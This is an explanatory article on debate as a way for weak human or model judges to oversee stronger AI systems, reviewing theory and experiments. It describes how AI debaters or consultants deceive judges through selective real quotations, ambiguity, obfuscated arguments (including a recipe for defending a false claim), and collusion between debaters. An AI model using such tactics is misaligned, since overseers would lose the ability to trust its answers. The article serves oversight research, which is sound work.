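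Selected evidence is also safe only if the selection is fair. In this experiment, the software guaranteed that every quotation appeared on the page it came from, but an AI could still mislead judges by choosing real quotations that support the wrong answer, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did. Many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging a research plan, have no page to quote that would answer the question.

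Shi and colleagues sensibly suggest asking people for their own verdict before they see any advice, but people may not stick to it. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants gave their own estimate first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. To preserve independent judgement, the developer has to keep the first verdict and use it, for example by sending an item to another reviewer whenever the verdict changes after the AI's advice.

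A specific objection that the judge can confirm, such as an input that makes a program crash, also leaves the judgement to the judge. The judge has much less left to decide when the AI gives a finished answer with persuasive reasons, lists candidates or fills in subtasks. These kinds of help can still be worth using where the AI is usually right and errors do little harm, because they save time and often raise average accuracy. But average accuracy is the wrong measure when the review is meant to find the AI's mistakes. Researchers should report how often people correct the AI on the items it gets wrong, with and without help.

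## Can a weak judge decide between two arguing AIs?

Judges can often confirm a specific flaw that they would never have found, but an AI has little reason to point out flaws in its own answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI look for them. In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person who may know much less than either system decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so training on these verdicts should reward each for exposing the other's false claims.

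"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections rather than listing every reason for either place. If the first AI switches to Hawaii halfway through, it loses because it has given up on Alaska.

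The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge only has to understand the last step of the dispute.

### Narrowing a long argument to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. The right answer is 172, but one AI, the claimant, says 173 because it has counted 1,001 as a prime. The judge has time to test one number but not all 1,024. The claimant therefore has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to 173. If they do, at least one of them is wrong. The other AI, the challenger, says which, and the claimant has to split that half in the same way:

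| Splits so far | Range in dispute | Claimant's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 5 | 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, the only question left is whether 1,001 is prime. The challenger points out that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and wins. The judge has added some small numbers and checked one multiplication. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 splits. If the claimant had given the right count at every stage, the challenger would have had no false figure to point to.

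Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. For example, a computer can count primes using little memory by testing one number at a time and storing only the current number and the running total. PSPACE also includes the question of who wins from a given position in Go, if the game's length is limited.

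A judge who checks a single AI's answer can settle questions in NP, the class described earlier. A reply from a second AI extends this. If H is the judge's rule, the claimant wins a two-statement debate about question q when

there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y.

Each further statement in the debate adds another quantifier ("there is" or "for every") to the questions the judge can decide. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

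The judge also has to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong step. If the computation has s simple steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is enough to identify the disputed step and see its two inputs and its output. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits.

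These results make several assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always find the best next statement.
- The judge applies the rule without mistakes. The theorem shows that a suitable rule exists for each problem in PSPACE, not that people follow it.
- The debaters really are opponents. Two systems that cooperated could agree to mislead the judge.

To use debate in practice, developers also need training to produce systems that play close to perfectly.

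People may be able to judge a step without understanding everything in it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to whether a certain object is unique. Both debaters agree that it is the "left adjoint" of another object, that the other object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of left adjoints can still conclude that the object is unique. But if a true statement contradicts what a judge already believes, the judge may reject it even when both debaters accept it. Irving and colleagues think that debate works only if judges are good enough to begin with, and they leave open whether people are. One remedy they list is a majority vote among judges, but this would not remove a mistake that most of them share.

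### Arguments too large to search

In the prime-counting example, the challenger could tell which half contained the false count. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happens when a challenger cannot tell where the error is. They ran debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters could avoid giving precise answers, or use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it meant. Rule changes dealt with these tactics. For instance, one rule let a debater question a teammate of the opponent who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. If the teammate's answer contradicted what the opponent said later, the judge would see the inconsistency.

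Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows where they are. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors. If claims keep being split this way and the honest debater has to guess each time, the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

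The two sides then look much alike to the judge. The honest debater says the argument contains a mistake but cannot say where, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would make a debate fail, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and as far as they could tell, nothing distinguished those arguments from honest ones.

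They also give a recipe. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

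Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can rely only on conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This reduces the complexity class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions with a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. Many computer scientists suspect that MA is no larger than NP, so nearly all of debate's theoretical advantage over checking a single answer could disappear. Debate might still save the judge time, but Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short enough to verify this way. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something from experience with many similar cases, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

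### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the challenger no longer has to locate the false step. The debate goes roughly like this:

1. One AI, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
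3. The prover chooses one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high, and divides that subclaim in turn.
4. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while giving no probability to all ten being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the mistake.

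The theorem has two parts. First, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that can keep it from profiting on average, using not much more computing power than the prover. Second, an honest prover can win if it knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being overturned, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, so a small ρ means a robust argument.

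For example, suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. But if a proof needs every one of its 100 steps, a single error in a random step destroys it, and each step has only a 1% chance of being the faulty one, so ρ is 100. To avoid false positives, the protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

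This answers the problem of obfuscated arguments, but much of it remains theoretical. The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so "not much more" applies only when q is small. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal also grows by a factor of ρ with each round, reaching about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and there are five rounds. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computing. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training would find one.

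The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by defining stability differently. The corrected theorem still assumes that the human verdict in the last round is right. The method addresses arguments too large to search, but it doesn't protect against most people misjudging the small claim at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope later protocols will solve.

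### Judges who lack information

In 2018, few AI systems were better than people at anything that a debate could test. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the second program had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the right digit beat all nine wrong digits for 88.9% of images. Without that requirement, the right digit won for only 74.4%.

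Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested human judges on a more realistic task. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations from it that software had verified.

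For comparison, the judge sometimes faced a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. It is meant to represent the worst case of training on human approval, a model that has learned to defend wrong answers as convincingly as right ones. Judges were right this often:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

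The debates between people also averaged fewer rounds than the consultancies (2.7 compared with 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers added consultancy partway through the experiment, so the same people did not take part in both under equal conditions.

GPT-4's debates did not help, probably because it was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and judges rated it worse at answering its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues therefore expect judges to become more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy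 as AI systems get better at arguing.

The judges' mistakes give some support to this. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed important evidence, which a better debater might have used. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a more skilled adviser would probably hide it better. But a better dishonest debater would also be harder to refute. Judges were also overconfident, since they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people.

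In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models of different strengths as consultants in a similar task with hidden stories. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. More agreement lowers accuracy only if it increases more for wrong answers than for right ones. If a judge agrees with a consultant's right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so an equal increase in a and b would leave accuracy unchanged.

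Debate can help judges who, unlike those asked about an unfamiliar story, already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had a view. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, though they still got about three claims in ten wrong. With a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and among people whose earlier beliefs were mainstream, it fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

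### Judges who lack ability

When a debater has read a story that the judge cannot see, a quotation can settle many disputes. Quotations help less when the judge can already see all the evidence but cannot work out what it means. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, in earlier research, debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the text themselves. Part of the benefit in hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than evaluating it. The paper also cites two studies from 2022 in which debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions.

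Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with weak language models and tested them on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. On these tasks, where the judge could see the whole problem, debate improved on consultancy by less than in the hidden-text experiments. They also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is a fairer comparison for most present uses of AI. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy, and as often as the consultant model is in open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues observe that both studies found open consultancy difficult to beat reliably. In their own test, showing people arguments for both answers brought no significant overall gain.

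In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models judge debates between other models to study how the outcome changes with the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They used Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings to measure general ability. More capable judges did better, so debate did not remove the disadvantage of having a weak judge. More capable debaters were not noticeably better at misleading judges, which is encouraging because it suggests that an opponent can cancel out a persuasive debater's advantage.

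They then estimated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one still, using whatever number of steps works best. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, meaning users would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 91% of the time, debate has an estimated 51.7% chance of success, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates for three other kinds of oversight are between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play would almost never succeed in those, so debate's higher figure is not evidence that it works better. The estimates come from fitted curves and from models instructed to deceive, so they indicate a trend rather than a precise limit for future systems.

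Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would give better training labels. One AI, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test and defended its answer. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole task judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

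| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
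| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement matters most for training.

Debate helped in the three pairs of models where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. An AI's help can weaken people's independent judgement in a similar way. Elasky and colleagues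 treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

They also found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This result supports showing a judge one independent critique, which uses fewer resources, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism in the original theory, in which successive rounds narrow a dispute to a single step. The debates between people that Michael and colleagues studied were also short, so none of these experiments shows that the narrowing works for very long arguments.

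Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels from their debates, so they could not tell whether training would amplify the errors that judges still accepted. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that human debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies. Finding them would probably require training AI systems to win debates and then measuring how often the dishonest side succeeds.

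### Questions beyond every expert

In all these experiments, someone could establish the right answer, for example by reading the story or running a program's tests. None had human judges decide debates on questions that no expert could answer, which is the situation debate is ultimately meant for. The most recent experiment used models much more capable than GPT-4, but the judges were also models, and a program could check the answers to the tasks.

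One partial test would be to hold debates on questions that nobody can answer yet but that later evidence will settle, such as the result of an experiment still in progress. Researchers could record the judges' verdicts and score them when the result arrives. They could do the same for mathematical claims that a proof assistant later confirms or refutes. The test would not cover questions that might never get an answer clear enough to score the judge against, such as whether a research programme has overlooked a danger.
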